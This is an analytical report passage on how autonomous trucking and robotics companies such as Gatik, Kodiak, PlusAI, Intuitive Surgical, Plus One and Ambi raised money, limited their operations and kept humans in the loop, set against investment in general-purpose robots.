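In August 2021 Gatik took the driver out of two trucks in Bentonville. They ran a 7.1-mile round trip, at up to 45 miles per hour, between a Walmart store that only fills online orders and one that is open to shoppers. Work Truck's *Gatik, Walmart Achieve Fully Driverless Deliveries* (2021) reported that the trucks ran only in fair weather. Gatik and Walmart called the deliveries fully driverless, but Crowe (2021) objected in *Gatik autonomous box trucks hit new milestone with Walmart* that an employee still sat in the passenger seat with an emergency brake. A second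 vehicle followed. A remote supervisor also watched each truck and could assist it but not steer it, according to FreightWaves' *Gatik fully removes the driver from its autonomous trucks*.

Each truck on the road therefore needed at least three people, including the driver of the second vehicle, while an ordinary truck needs one. Narang said the service could be profitable once each supervisor handled two trucks. That ratio is close to the break-even of 1.7 vehicles per operator in the earlier invented example, but it would be profitable only if the other two people were no longer needed.

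The observer stayed for almost four years, though Gatik had planned to move faster. Fortune's *Your groceries will get stocked by robots and delivered by self-driving trucks* (2023) reported that Gatik expected 25 trucks serving the grocer Kroger to be fully autonomous by 2024. In October 2024 Gatik promised customers, investors and the public that it would not run trucks with nobody aboard until it had completed its safety case. It hired Edge Case Research, a safety engineering firm, and TÜV SÜD, which later assessed Fernride's system, to examine the safety case. Transport Topics' *Gatik AI Partners With Experts for Autonomous Safety Audit* quoted Campbell as saying that companies had claimed to be safe before and then suffered setbacks, which had reduced trust in the industry.

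Gatik finally began running trucks with no one on board in mid-2025. Gatik (2026) said it did so after outside organizations had successfully reviewed "critical components" of its safety framework, but it had promised a review of the complete system. Still, it had publicly set a condition for removing the last person and got at least part of the outside review before doing so. Of all Gatik's limits, this one is the most likely to have been motivated by safety, although the company may also have needed the extra time to finish the software.

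### The money raised

Gatik's early investors included Dynamo Ventures and Trucks VC, which had both backed Starsky. RoboticsTomorrow's *Gatik Launches from Stealth; Brings Autonomous Delivery Logistics to Walmart* (2019) lists them in the seed round. The table combines that article with Morris's *Autonomous delivery startup Gatik raises $25 million in Series A funding* (2020), Robotics & Automation News' *Gatik raises $85 million in Series B funding* (2021) and the company's later announcements.

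| Date | Round | Amount | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Seed | $4.5 million | Innovation Endeavors |
| November 2020 | Series A | $25 million | Wittington Ventures, Innovation Endeavors |
| August 2021 | Series B | $85 million | Koch Disruptive Technologies |
| May 2024 | Strategic investment | $30 million | Isuzu, the truck maker |
| June and August 2024 | Strategic investments | Not disclosed | Itochu, Nippon Express |
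| August 2026 | Series D | $200 million | Qatar Investment Authority, Koch Disruptive Technologies |

The disclosed amounts add up to $344.5 million, but the real total is higher. *Gatik raises $200M to scale driverless freight to thousands* (Wasson, 2026) cites a Forbes figure of roughly $270 million before the Series D, and the $200 million from that round brings the total to about $470 million. *Gatik raises $200m for driverless trucks, led by QIA and Koch* (Dina, 2026) gives about $500 million. The difference could be rounding, or money raised between January and August. Either way, some $125 million to $155 million must have come from Itochu, Nippon Express and other investments missing from the table.

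This is about a tenth of what Aurora has raised and more than 20 times Starsky's total. Gatik did not disclose a valuation for either the Series A or the Series D, so it is impossible to say how highly investors rate it compared with its rivals.

Several of Gatik's investors could use its trucks or supply them. Ryder, which joined the Series B, leases trucks to Gatik and maintains them. Starsky had to pay for that work out of its thin margins. Koch Industries owns both the investor Koch Disruptive Technologies and the paper company Georgia-Pacific. Mui (2022) reports in *Sam’s Clubs in the Dallas area are getting toilet paper deliveries* that Gatik agreed in 2022 to deliver Georgia-Pacific's toilet paper and tableware to 34 Sam's Club stores around Dallas.

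### Contracts, orders and revenue

In January 2026 Gatik announced contracts worth $600 million over five years. Insurance Journal's *Autonomous Trucking Firm Gatik Inks Contracts Worth $600 Million* (2026) reported that $400 million of this was from "take-or-pay" agreements signed in the second half of 2025, under which customers pay for a minimum amount of service even if they use less. This is a firmer commitment than Locomation's customers ever made. But Gatik still needs the trucks, because a supplier normally has to be able to provide the service before it can collect.

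Contracted revenue is what customers have agreed to pay in future, whereas earned revenue is for work already done. Spread evenly, $600 million over five years comes to $120 million a year. Aurora's plan for late 2026 implies yearly revenue of about $400,000 per truck. At that rate Gatik would need:

$120 million / $400,000 = 300 trucks

Gatik had ten driverless trucks in January and dozens in August, so it probably now earns far less than $120 million a year, even with some income from trucks with safety drivers. Narang said in August that the contracts had grown, but he would not say whether Gatik was profitable.

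Gatik had completed 85,000 driverless orders by then, and it says 99% of its deliveries arrive on time. In January the company reported 60,000 orders in just over 10,000 driverless miles, or about six orders per mile, so each truck must have carried many orders at once. Gatik completed only 25,000 more orders in the next seven months, although its fleet had grown several times over. Perhaps the new customers' orders were larger. The order count is of little use to investors because its growth can slow while the business expands.

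The January mileage is also too low to show much about safety. Gatik reported no incidents, but 10,000 miles without one show only that the rate is probably below one per 3,300 miles. The company had recorded about 2,000 driverless hours, or a little over eight days of nonstop operation for each of ten trucks. So its claim that trucks ran nearly 24 hours a day must have applied mainly to trucks with safety drivers, or to driverless trucks that had only just started.

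### How the limits loosened

| | 2019–2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Vans, then box trucks of 11 to 20 feet | Box trucks of 26 and 30 feet |
| Routes | Fixed, under 10 miles | Flexible, up to 400 miles |
| Roads | City and suburban streets | Streets and highways |
| Weather for driverless runs | Fair | Includes light rain and snow |
| People on board | Safety driver, then an observer | Nobody on the driverless routes |

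The change in routing removes much of the original simplicity. Customers can now add or remove stops as demand changes, as EVMagz explains, and a network may have dozens of pickup and drop-off points. Thirty points can be paired in 435 ways (30 × 29 / 2), compared with one pair on the old Walmart route. Many of these routes share roads, so Gatik does not have to test each one separately. But it must approve many more roads and junctions, some of which a truck will pass only occasionally.

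Most of Gatik's driverless trips must have been far shorter than 400 miles, since 25 trips of that length would have accounted for all the driverless miles it had reported by January. A 2026 press report quoted on Gatik's website describes a truck with no one in the cab driving to a Walmart about four miles from the distribution center. The 400-mile figure may also refer to a full day's circuit with many stops.

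Gatik still carries goods only between businesses and stays out of cross-country freight, but it is expanding quickly within that market. PepsiCo signed an agreement in June 2026 and had 41 driverless trucks on its snack routes by late August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gatik raises $200M to grow driverless fleet past 100 trucks this year* (2026). The trucks serve about 250 shops in three states. SiliconANGLE gives a year-end target of 100 or more trucks, while FleetOwner's *Gatik secures $200M to scale driverless middle-mile operations* (2026) gives one of several hundred. Gatik's forecasts have been too optimistic before. Campbell's slides projected more than 300 autonomous vehicles by the end of 2025. Gatik now plans to have thousands, mass-produced by Isuzu at a South Carolina plant due to open in late 2027.

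### What the investors were paying for

Gatik (2026) published statements from its Series D investors. Celeste Dauner of Koch Disruptive Technologies came closest to praising the narrow domain, saying Gatik had been "building scale around a focused, highly practical application of autonomy". Tasha Keeney of the fund manager ARK Invest also mentioned regional networks, but when discussing changes to supply chains as a whole. ARK's founder, Cathie Wood, wanted "scalable commercial execution". The Qatar Investment Authority's representative talked about the future of freight infrastructure.

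Justin Smith-Lorenzetti of Intact Private Capital was the only investor to mention safety standards, and he listed them alongside proven technology and the ability to operate at scale. Intact tripled its commitment because it expected Gatik to lead autonomous freight "across North America". Statements in a press release are weak evidence of investors' private reasoning, but none of them suggested that Gatik should stay small or keep to simple routes.

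The timing of Gatik's fundraising also supports this. By the end of 2021, when its limits were tightest, Gatik had raised $114.5 million, about a quarter of its total. In 2021, TuSimple raised more than $1 billion from its stock market listing alone. Gatik's largest round came after it had removed the observers, moved onto highways and signed large contracts, and the effects of these changes are hard to separate. Investors most likely valued the short routes as a quick way to get paying customers and working trucks, then paid much more for the prospect of expansion. Kodiak, another truck developer, has also expanded its business from a narrow start.

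Gatik is therefore good evidence that a company can start with a strict scope limit and stay funded. But Gatik relaxed its limits as its software improved, so its case does little to show that investors will support a company that keeps them.

### Humble Robotics

In November 2026, the San Francisco start-up Humble Robotics raised a $51 million Series A, led by Obvious Ventures, for electric trucks that will carry containers between ports, rail terminals and warehouses. The round brought the company's total funding to $75 million less than a year after its founding, although it had not yet moved any freight commercially (Stanciuc, 2026, *Humble Robotics raises $51m for electric trucks with no driver’s cab*). Gatik had raised $4.5 million before it started working for Walmart.

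Humble is aiming for routes of less than 250 miles (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *Humble Robotics targets regional freight with autonomous, electric Class 8 trucks*). This limit leaves plenty of room to grow, since 87% of American truck freight by weight traveled less than that distance in 2021. That share overstates the market, though, because a ton carried 20 miles counts as much as a ton carried 2,000. The truck's maximum range of 200 miles on a charge is also an obvious engineering reason for the limit.

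Humble's investors accepted a restricted area, but they were not backing a cautious approach to autonomy. The truck has no cab, which makes it 20% lighter than conventional trucks built for the same work. Without a cab, Humble cannot put a safety driver behind the wheel on public roads, as Gatik did for years. It will have to prove its software in other vehicles, on closed sites or under remote supervision before the truck carries its first paying load.

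## Kodiak and PlusAI: a limited product first, driverless highways next

Gatik ran its first driverless trucks on short city routes. Kodiak found even easier roads in the oilfields of West Texas. Don Burnette, a veteran of Google's self-driving project, co-founded Kodiak in 2018, and it has hauled freight between Dallas and Houston with safety drivers since 2019. *Kodiak’s autonomous course correction* (Adler, 2024) reported that the company postponed driverless highway service in July 2024 to concentrate on the oilfields. PlusAI, another Silicon Valley truck developer, limited how much its system did rather than where it operated, and sold a system that needed a driver to watch the road. By 2026 both companies were asking investors to fund driverless highway trucks.

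### Hauling sand in the Permian Basin

Kodiak's oilfield customer is Atlas Energy Solutions, which supplies the sand that oil companies pump into wells to hold open cracks in the rock. The trucks carry it largely over private roads where traffic averages less than 20 miles per hour, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Speed matters a great deal for safety, because the energy of a moving truck rises with the square of its speed. At 65 miles per hour a truck has more than ten times as much energy as at 20:

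(65 / 20)² = 10.6

A truck that gets stuck on a slow, quiet road can also usually stop and wait for remote help, as Fernride's trucks do in their yards. The oilfield still has hazards, though. Kodiak AI's *America needs autonomous trucks* mentions dust storms and flash floods.

The private roads also have commercial advantages. MarketBeat reported that they allow heavier loads than public roads, and one Kodiak truck can now pull three trailers there. Atlas owns the trucks, so Kodiak avoids the cost of buying them, one of the costs that hurt Starsky. But Kodiak pays for much of the sensor and computer hardware. It spent $22 million on property and equipment in 2025, almost six times its revenue.

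Kodiak began driverless work in December 2024 with two trucks. *Kodiak AI Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Wallace, 2026) reports that the company had delivered 37 trucks by the end of September 2026 and expected to reach the mid-40s by the end of the year. Atlas has committed to 100, and Kodiak plans to finish delivering them by mid-2027.

By September these trucks had completed about 58,000 hours of paid driverless work, according to 中财网's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026). The total three months earlier was a little over 40,000. With about 36 trucks on average, that comes to:

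18,000 hours / (36 trucks × 92 days) = 5.4 hours per truck per day

A human driver may legally drive for 11 hours in a shift. Some of the trucks may have arrived recently or spent much of the day waiting to load. Either way, Atlas was not yet getting the long working days that are supposed to be a main benefit of removing the driver.

At 20 miles per hour, 58,000 hours is about 1.2 million miles, too few to show how often the trucks would kill someone. MarketBeat also mentions "early insurance parity", which presumably means that insurers charge about as much for Kodiak's trucks as for ordinary ones. That would be useful evidence, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk, but we could learn little from it about highways.

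### The cash behind the change of plan

Kodiak's accounts may explain why it wanted an oilfield customer in 2024. The annual figures below come from Kodiak AI (2026), and the quarterly ones from Wallace.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $14.9 million | $3.8 million | $3.0 million |
| Operating loss | $61.7 million | $112.6 million | $50.4 million |
| Cash used, including equipment | $54.2 million | $116.5 million | $38 million |
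| Cash and securities at the end | $16.7 million | $120.7 million | $114 million |
| Driverless trucks at the end | 2 | 20 | 37 |

The company started 2024 with $29 million and spent an average of $4.5 million a month. Without new money it would have run out in July, the month it changed its plan. It got through the year by raising $45 million from investors who paid upfront for shares they would receive later. Its shortage of cash gave it a strong reason to look for a customer who could use driverless trucks soon, whatever it thought about the dangers of highways.

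Kodiak's fall in revenue in 2025 looks worse than it was, because $13.7 million of its 2024 revenue came in the last three months of that year, which suggests a large one-off payment. Revenue then grew again from a low base, reaching $3 million in the third quarter of 2026, almost four times the figure for a year earlier. But the $3 million included $0.5 million of one-off defense work, and the operating loss was still about 17 times revenue.

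Kodiak went public in September 2025 by merging with a SPAC, Ares Acquisition Corporation II, in a deal that valued it at about $2.5 billion. The merger brought in only $26 million after transaction costs, so the SPAC's shareholders had evidently withdrawn most of their money, as many of Embark's had. Investors put in another $145 million by buying preferred shares, which rank ahead of ordinary ones. Kodiak reported a net loss of $585.5 million for the year, but about 80% of it came from accounting entries that used no cash, such as the rising value of shares promised to earlier investors.

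When it listed, Kodiak had 10 trucks working without drivers and was already promising a highway launch in the second half of 2026. Its new shareholders were therefore buying a small working business and a plan for a much larger one. The shares rose in August 2026, when Haberler's *Kodiak AI hisseleri yükseldi* (2026) reported on the coming highway service and an "outperform" rating from the investment bank Oppenheimer.

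By then Kodiak had already needed more money, and in May 2026 it raised roughly $100 million by selling shares at a discount to the market price. Its cash figures are consistent with this, since it held $114 million at the end of September, when its spending of about $111 million over nine months would otherwise have left it with less than $10 million. At the rate it was spending, it had about six months of cash left when May began. Investors were still willing to fund it, but it was in a poor position to wait for a better price.

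Kodiak expected to use $42 million to $44 million in the last quarter of 2026. At the middle of that range, the runway from the end of September is:

$114 million / $43 million per quarter = 2.7 quarters, or 8 months

Kodiak's money would last until about the end of May 2027, and Aurora's until October. Kodiak does not expect to cover its own costs until 2029, so it will have to go back to investors more than once.

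### The Dallas to Houston lane

Kodiak chose a 219-mile stretch of Interstate 45 between Dallas and Houston for its first driverless highway service. It has driven more than 3.5 million miles there with its software in control and a safety driver aboard, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). That equals about 16,000 one-way trips. Aurora had started on the same corridor in spring 2025 with much more money.

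In August 2026 Kodiak began daily practice runs with the hardware and software it intends to use. Its trucks completed deliveries without the observer taking control, including on the surface streets at each end of the route. Kodiak also tested trucks on closed tracks with nobody aboard, where it could stage situations too rare to encounter reliably on public roads or too dangerous to try there.

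The launch will be small. Five trucks with nobody in the cab will run every day for IKEA Supply, as part of a longer route between a distribution center in Baytown and a store in Frisco. On December 1, 2026, *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026) still described Kodiak as nearing its driverless highway debut, which the company was promising before the end of the month.

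Kodiak has said it will launch only when its safety case is complete. It tracks progress with its Autonomy Readiness Measure, the percentage of the claims and evidence in the safety case that are "materially complete". Kodiak AI (2026) gives most of the readings.

| Date in 2026 | Readiness |
|---|---|
| February | 84% |
| April | 86% |
| End of July | 91% |
| End of August | 93% |
| End of October | 99% |

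The measure counts the finished pieces of a safety argument, so a reading of 93% does not mean that a truck is 93% safe or would complete 93% of its trips. The unfinished pieces may be the most important. In a hypothetical safety case with 200 pieces, completing 198 would give a reading of 99%, even if one of the missing pieces was proof that the backup brakes work. When Kodiak stood at 99%, the remaining work did include checking the primary and backup controls, according to Wallace.

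Kodiak also decides for itself what goes into the safety case and when a piece is complete. Heavy Duty Trucking noted that the percentage is not an independent safety rating. Gatik and Fernride at least had outside engineers look at part of their work. Still, Kodiak's chief executive can give investors a number on an earnings call and show that it is rising, which Starsky could not do.

That has its own risk, because shareholders now expect the number to reach 100% by a date Kodiak has promised, which gives its managers a reason to judge the last few pieces generously. The number rose by two points in August and by six over the next two months. The engineers may simply have finished a lot of work scheduled for the autumn, but only someone who could read the safety case would know.

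Kodiak develops a separate safety case for each kind of place where its trucks work. The highway case builds on the oilfield one, which presumably saves work on parts that both need, such as braking and fault detection. But the highway case also has to cover high speeds and ordinary motorists, and two years of slow driving on private roads provide only limited preparation for those.

In late October Kodiak announced an agreement with the carrier DTL Transport to put its system into 75 long-haul trucks that DTL will own and operate (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak Lines Up Fleets for Driverless Trucking*, 2026). Burnette believes it is the first binding agreement for long-haul autonomy any company has announced. If so, it is firmer than Aurora's memorandum with Hirschbach, and much firmer than Locomation's deals, which depended on a system that never worked. DTL committed before Kodiak had run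 any driverless highway service, so at least one customer was willing to rely on the plan.

### Why Kodiak did not stay in the oilfield

Kodiak aims to have 200 trucks running without supervision by the end of 2027, bringing in more than $50 million a year, or about $250,000 per truck. At that rate the 100 trucks for Atlas would earn $25 million a year. This is only half of what Kodiak spent on research and development in 2025. To match the roughly $154 million in cash it expected to use in 2026, it would need:

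$154 million / $250,000 = 616 trucks

Even that leaves out the cost of running the extra trucks. The Atlas contract alone could not support a company of Kodiak's size.

Kodiak may still have been able to survive without going onto highways. The company puts the industrial market at $67 billion, and $154 million is about 0.2% of that. A cheaper company might have survived on work in mines, quarries and oilfields if it found more customers like Atlas. It would also have faced competition, since Heavy Duty Trucking reported that Aurora has agreed to haul sand on public roads in the same region for Detmar Logistics. But Kodiak puts the worldwide long-haul market at about $4 trillion, roughly 60 times the industrial market. Its target for the end of 2029 is 5,000 trucks and more than $1 billion a year, and its finance chief expects most of the trucks to be long-haul.

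By October 2026, according to FleetOwner, Burnette was talking publicly about prioritizing highway uses. He had always been open about that aim, and when he announced the Atlas deal he looked forward to selling trucks "not only in the Permian Basin, but also over-the-road". Kodiak's clearest published reason for moving to highways is the size of the market. In an interview reproduced in thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Kodiak ai self driving truck ceo interview*, Burnette called safe operation "table stakes" and said customers care most about how efficiently a truck fits into their business. If he is right, customers will refuse an unsafe truck but will not pay much extra for one that is safer than it needs to be.

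The oilfield was therefore a stage in Kodiak's plan. Starting on slow private roads reduced the danger to the public, but Kodiak chose them when it was short of cash and never proposed to stay there. Its refusal to remove the highway observers before the safety case is complete is better evidence of caution, because the condition is published and keeping the observers costs money. This commitment would face its first hard test if the last 1% were not ready by the promised date and Kodiak had to delay with only about five months of cash left.

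Kodiak could keep raising money only if investors expected it to become much larger, and it had told them that most of that growth would come from highways. Investors therefore didn't need to tell Kodiak to leave the oilfield, and nobody has shown that they did.

### PlusAI's supervised system

PlusAI began in 2016. Its first commercial product, PlusDrive, was a level 2 system that steered a truck and controlled its speed on the highway while the driver supervised. Because a driver was there to take over, PlusAI could sell PlusDrive years before it had a driverless truck.

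A product like this has the same economic problem as Peloton's platoons. At the invented prices used for Peloton, smoother driving that saved 10% of a truck's fuel would be worth $6,000 a year, and the carrier would have to pay some of that to PlusAI. Removing the driver would be worth more than 13 times as much. A supervised system might also prevent crashes and make the job less tiring.

PlusAI raised about $420 million in early 2021, adding to the roughly $200 million it had before. Its valuation has since fallen substantially. The first two rows below come from 金融界's *满帮收购的自动驾驶名企，谋求第三次SPAC上市* (2026), and the others from Heavy Duty Trucking's *PlusAI Going Public to Fund Autonomous Truck Launch* (2026).

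| Date | Deal | Valuation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Private funding round | More than $1 billion | Completed |
| May 2021 | Merger with Hennessy Capital Investment Corp. V | About $3.3 billion, including new money | Ended in November 2021 |
| June 2025 | Merger with Churchill Capital Corp IX | $1.2 billion | Ended in April 2026 |
| September 2026 | Merger with Texas Ventures Acquisition III Corp. | About $800 million, before new money | Agreed |

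The 2021 figure includes about $500 million that the company expected to receive, so it is not directly comparable with the latest one. If PlusAI received everything on offer in the 2026 deal, the combined company would be worth about $1.1 billion, a third of the 2021 figure. PlusAI blamed market conditions for the end of the Churchill deal and said its existing investors would support another funding round.

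The supervised system clearly did not earn enough to free PlusAI from this search for capital. If sales had covered its costs, the company could have waited for a better market. Instead it agreed to a valuation a third lower than in the deal that had just failed. This does not prove that investors disliked supervised driving, since they had been ready to value PlusAI at $3.3 billion in 2021, when it was promoting PlusDrive as a product it could sell right away. But valuations were very high that year, and Embark and TuSimple, which had no such product, reached $5 billion and $8.5 billion.

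The new merger could bring PlusAI up to about $300 million. Investors have committed just over $60 million, and the other $236 million is in the SPAC's trust, where its shareholders can still withdraw it. If they withdraw as large a share as the shareholders in Kodiak's SPAC did, PlusAI will receive little more than the committed $60 million. The merger appears to be still pending as of December 2026.

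PlusAI says it will use the money to build its technology into trucks with their manufacturers and to start selling factory-built autonomous trucks in 2027. It is asking investors to fund the driverless product, though it already has a supervised one to sell. The emphasis probably changed mainly because of the economics of keeping a driver. Nothing suggests that PlusAI ever meant the driver to be a permanent safeguard. Like Locomation, it kept a human in the truck largely because supervised driving was the part of autonomy it could sell first. It now has to persuade the SPAC's shareholders to leave their money in a company that does not plan to launch its main product until 2027.

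## Robots with narrow tasks and human help, and the money going to general-purpose robots

PlusAI's supervised trucks need a paid driver, which limits how much a carrier will pay for them. Outside road transport, a business can be very profitable even when a person controls every machine. Intuitive Surgical, whose robots move only when a surgeon moves them, made about $2.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Two much smaller firms, Plus One Robotics and Ambi Robotics, sell robots that handle parcels and rely on people when something goes wrong. But venture investors have put far more money into companies that want to build one robot, or one piece of software, for almost any job.

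### Intuitive Surgical

Intuitive's main product, the da Vinci, is closer to a remotely driven machine than to an automated one. The surgeon sits at a console, watches a magnified image from inside the patient's body and moves a pair of hand controls. The robot's arms copy those movements on a smaller scale, using instruments inserted through small cuts, and software filters out hand tremor.

The first- and second-quarter figures below come from Intuitive Surgical's *Intuitive Announces First Quarter Earnings* (2026) and *Intuitive Announces Second Quarter Earnings* (2026). The third-quarter figures come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuitive Surgical Q3 2026* (2026) and dpa-AFX's *Intuitive Surgical Inc. Reports Fall In Q3 Profit* (2026).

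| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Net profit |
|---|---|---|
| First | $2.77 billion | $822 million |
| Second | $2.89 billion | $818 million |
| Third | $3.05 billion | $523 million |

Profit fell in the third quarter because of a $450 million charge for settling litigation. Revenue still rose 22% from a year earlier, to about a thousand times Kodiak's revenue in the same quarter.

Most of this money comes from robots that hospitals already have. Recurring revenue, which includes replacement instruments and servicing, made up 84% of the third-quarter total, according to Bannon (2026), in *What Intuitive Surgical (ISRG) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. Surgeons performed slightly more than 10,000 procedures a day with the company's systems, so the recurring revenue per procedure was roughly:

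$3.05 billion × 84% / (10,000 × 92 days) = $2,800

A hospital pays this on top of the surgeon's fee. In the earlier calculation for remote operators, having one person per machine lost money. It works in surgery because the hospital needs a surgeon with or without a robot, and it buys the robot for greater precision and smaller cuts. A shop gets the same goods whether a person or a computer drives the truck, so a trucking developer has to find most of its savings in the driver's wage.

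Keeping the surgeon in control protects patients and leaves medical decisions to someone licensed to make them. It was also good product design. No software could have performed these operations when Intuitive began selling the da Vinci around 2000, so the company could not have chosen a more autonomous product and gave up no obvious sales by keeping the surgeon in control. Its success is therefore weak evidence that investors will pay for restraint.

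### Plus One Robotics

In Plus One Robotics' *The Missing Middle*, chief executive Erik Nieves explains his business by comparing surgical robots with a car factory's welding robots. A surgeon can deal with the unexpected but controls only one robot, while a few people can look after 200 welding robots that repeat the same movements. Nieves wanted one person to help many robots with work that varies.

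Plus One, a Texas company founded in 2016, sells vision software for robot arms that pick up parcels in warehouses. A camera photographs the pile, and the software chooses a parcel and tells the arm how to reach it. If the software's confidence is too low, it sends the image to a remote helper, whom the company calls a crew chief. The crew chief chooses the next parcel and the arm carries on. This usually takes about six seconds, according to Robotics 24/7's *How supervised autonomy keeps robot arms moving*.

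One crew chief can look after 20 or more robots, according to Plus One Robotics' *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief*. If each request for help takes six seconds, a crew chief working without pause could answer 600 an hour, or 30 from each of 20 robots. A parcel robot makes at least 25 picks a minute, or 1,500 an hour, so the crew chief could help with at most 2% of its picks. The share would be lower in practice, because requests would otherwise have to queue.

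At that ratio, a crew chief who costs $30 an hour, as in the earlier invented example, adds only $1.50 to the cost of each robot-hour, so Plus One would save little by eliminating the role.

Nieves expects to keep people involved permanently. He told Robotics 24/7 that a warehouse that trained its software on every item in stock and then sent everyone home would run well for about two days, until a new package or promotional wrapper arrived. Plus One trains later versions of its software on the crew chiefs' answers, but leaves some out. For instance, when a box bursts, the robot should not learn to put the loose contents on a conveyor built for parcels. Leaving out such answers protects the sorting equipment and the customer's orders. Nieves justifies the human fallback by uptime and reliability, so it is mainly good product design.

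Investors had put nearly $100 million into Plus One by March 2023, including a $50 million Series C that month, according to FreightWaves' *Plus One Robotics raises $50M for AI-powered parcel handling*. The company does not appear to have announced another round since. Built In's *Plus One Robotics*, a company profile on a jobs site, listed 65 employees and several vacancies in mid-2026.

Its survival does not prove that customers cover its costs. If each employee costs $200,000 a year (an invented figure), the annual payroll is $13 million, and the Series C alone could have covered it for nearly four years. But a small payroll is an advantage of a narrow product, whereas Aurora's operations use $50 million in less than three weeks.

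### Ambi Robotics

Ambi Robotics, founded in 2018 in Berkeley, California, makes robots that sort parcels into sacks and larger containers. Its software estimates a parcel's shape from camera images and picks a spot where suction cups should hold. The robot then lifts the parcel and places it with others going the same way. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor and a co-founder of Ambi, writes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025) that the robot works without supervision, but that it drops a package a few times an hour and a person helps.

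He wrote that over four years the robots had sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded a combined 22 years of operating data. That is about 500 packages per hour of robot operation. At that rate, three drops an hour would mean one failure in about 170 packages. This is acceptable because a dropped parcel seldom hurts anyone and a worker can pick it up.

Ambi has used this data to improve its robots and develop a new one. *PRIME-1*, by Satish, Mahler and Goldberg, describes a general vision model trained in two stages. The model first trained on ten million unlabeled pairs of images, each showing the same scene from two viewpoints, and learned to reconstruct image data from one viewpoint to the other. This taught it about three-dimensional shape. It then trained on a smaller set of labeled examples to prepare for particular jobs.

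The model made 19% less error in estimating depth than the best one Ambi had been using in its warehouses, and 16% less in predicting whether a grip would hold. The error in estimating depth rose by 23% when the team replaced Ambi's own images with public ones for the first stage.

Ambi introduced AmbiStack, a robot that stacks boxes on pallets, in January 2025, the same month it announced PRIME-1. Stacking uses many of the same skills as sorting, such as judging the shape of an unfamiliar box and gripping it securely. The robot also has to plan where each box should go, which Ambi trained it to do partly in simulation. By May 2026 the robot was working in logistics hubs across the United States, according to Ambi Robotics (2026).

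Customers helped pay for the data. In March 2022, Pitney Bowes and Ambi Robotics announced a $23 million expansion of Ambi's sorting robots in the shipping company's American hubs. Ambi raised $26 million in 2021 and $32 million in October 2022. Ambi Robotics' *Press releases*, which runs to May 2026, lists no funding round after that. In February 2026, the company began licensing its robots' skills to partners, which lets it expand without building every machine itself.

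Goldberg recommends starting with specific tasks because a robot can earn money and collect data before it can do everything. He gives no indication that Ambi started with parcels as a safety precaution.

### The funding of general-purpose robots

Humanoid robots are shaped roughly like people, which should let them work in places designed for people. Figure builds both humanoid robots and their software. Physical Intelligence and Skild AI concentrate on models that could control many kinds of robot.

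| Company | Funding round | Valuation | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | More than $1 billion (September 2025) | $39 billion | Not published |
| Skild AI | $1.4 billion (January 2026) | More than $14 billion | About $30 million in 2025 |
| Physical Intelligence | $600 million (November 2025) | $5.6 billion | Not published |
| Ambi Robotics | $32 million (October 2022) | Not published | Not published |
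| Plus One Robotics | $50 million (March 2023) | Not published | Not published |

Skild raised about 14 times as much in a single round as Plus One had raised in total by 2023. Another humanoid maker, Apptronik, raised a further $520 million in early 2026, bringing its total to nearly $1 billion, according to Developments Today's *Apptronik Approaches $1 Billion in Total Funding* (2026). The Robot Report said Apptronik planned to spend some of the money on increasing production and on sites for training robots.

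The contrast is a little exaggerated because Plus One and Ambi last raised money when investors were less excited about robots. They also may not have needed or wanted a billion dollars. Still, McCormick and Beard (2026), in *Many Small Steps for Robots, One Giant Leap for Mankind*, also say that companies pursuing general robots have received most of the recent venture money in robotics. Evan Beard runs Standard Bots, which sells robot arms for particular factory and warehouse jobs, so he has an interest in steering investors away from general robots.

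### Step by step, or straight to a general robot

Goldberg and Beard both think the main obstacle to a general robot is data. Language models learned from text and images that already existed, and Goldberg estimates that a person would need 100,000 years to read and view them all. When he wrote in August 2025, the largest collection of data from remotely controlled robots held about one year's worth. At that rate, collecting as much data for robots would take 100,000 years.

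The obvious substitutes, video and simulation, have gaps. A video of someone opening a jar shows the order of the movements, but not how hard the person grips or how much the lid resists. Simulators work well for walking and flying but are much less reliable for handling objects, where a tiny error in friction or position can determine whether a glass stays in the gripper.

McCormick and Beard therefore recommend selling robots for jobs they can nearly do already. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time and repeats a task 1,000 times a day fails 50 times a day. Standard Bots has a person take control remotely when the robot fails, then trains the robot on the corrections. The company says this brings failures close to zero within weeks. Customers pay for the robots upfront, which also covers the cost of collecting the data. Beard reported more than 300 robots in use and sales running at $24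 million a year.

The main reply comes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued in 2019 that general methods backed by more computing power eventually beat systems that experts design for particular problems. Goldberg accepts that this will probably happen in robotics, but he disputes the timing and doubts that investors will wait long.

Developments in 2026 weaken his estimate. In July Xiaomi introduced a general robot model trained on more than 100,000 hours of people handling objects in homes, shops and factories. That is over 11 years of data, and ten times what Satish and colleagues had listed for Physical Intelligence's model 18 months earlier. Collecting another 100,000 years' worth would take slightly less than four more tenfold increases:

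11 years × 10⁴ = 110,000 years

If each took 18 months, that would be about six years. Such growth may be impossible to sustain. Xiaomi's data also did not depend on a particular robot, so an hour of it may be less useful than an hour from a working machine. But Goldberg's estimate of 100,000 years assumes that data collection never speeds up, and it already has. A general robot may also need far less data than a language model.

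General-purpose models are also becoming more reliable. In April the developer Generalist announced a model that succeeded 99% of the time at jobs such as folding boxes, according to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026). The next month Figure livestreamed its humanoids handling packages for eight hours without human help. The Robot Beat (2026), a news digest, put their speed at about three seconds per package, or 20 a minute. Plus One's specialized arms handle 25 or more a minute, so the gap in speed was already small. Eight hours is too short to test Nieves's claim that an unattended robot runs into trouble after about two days.

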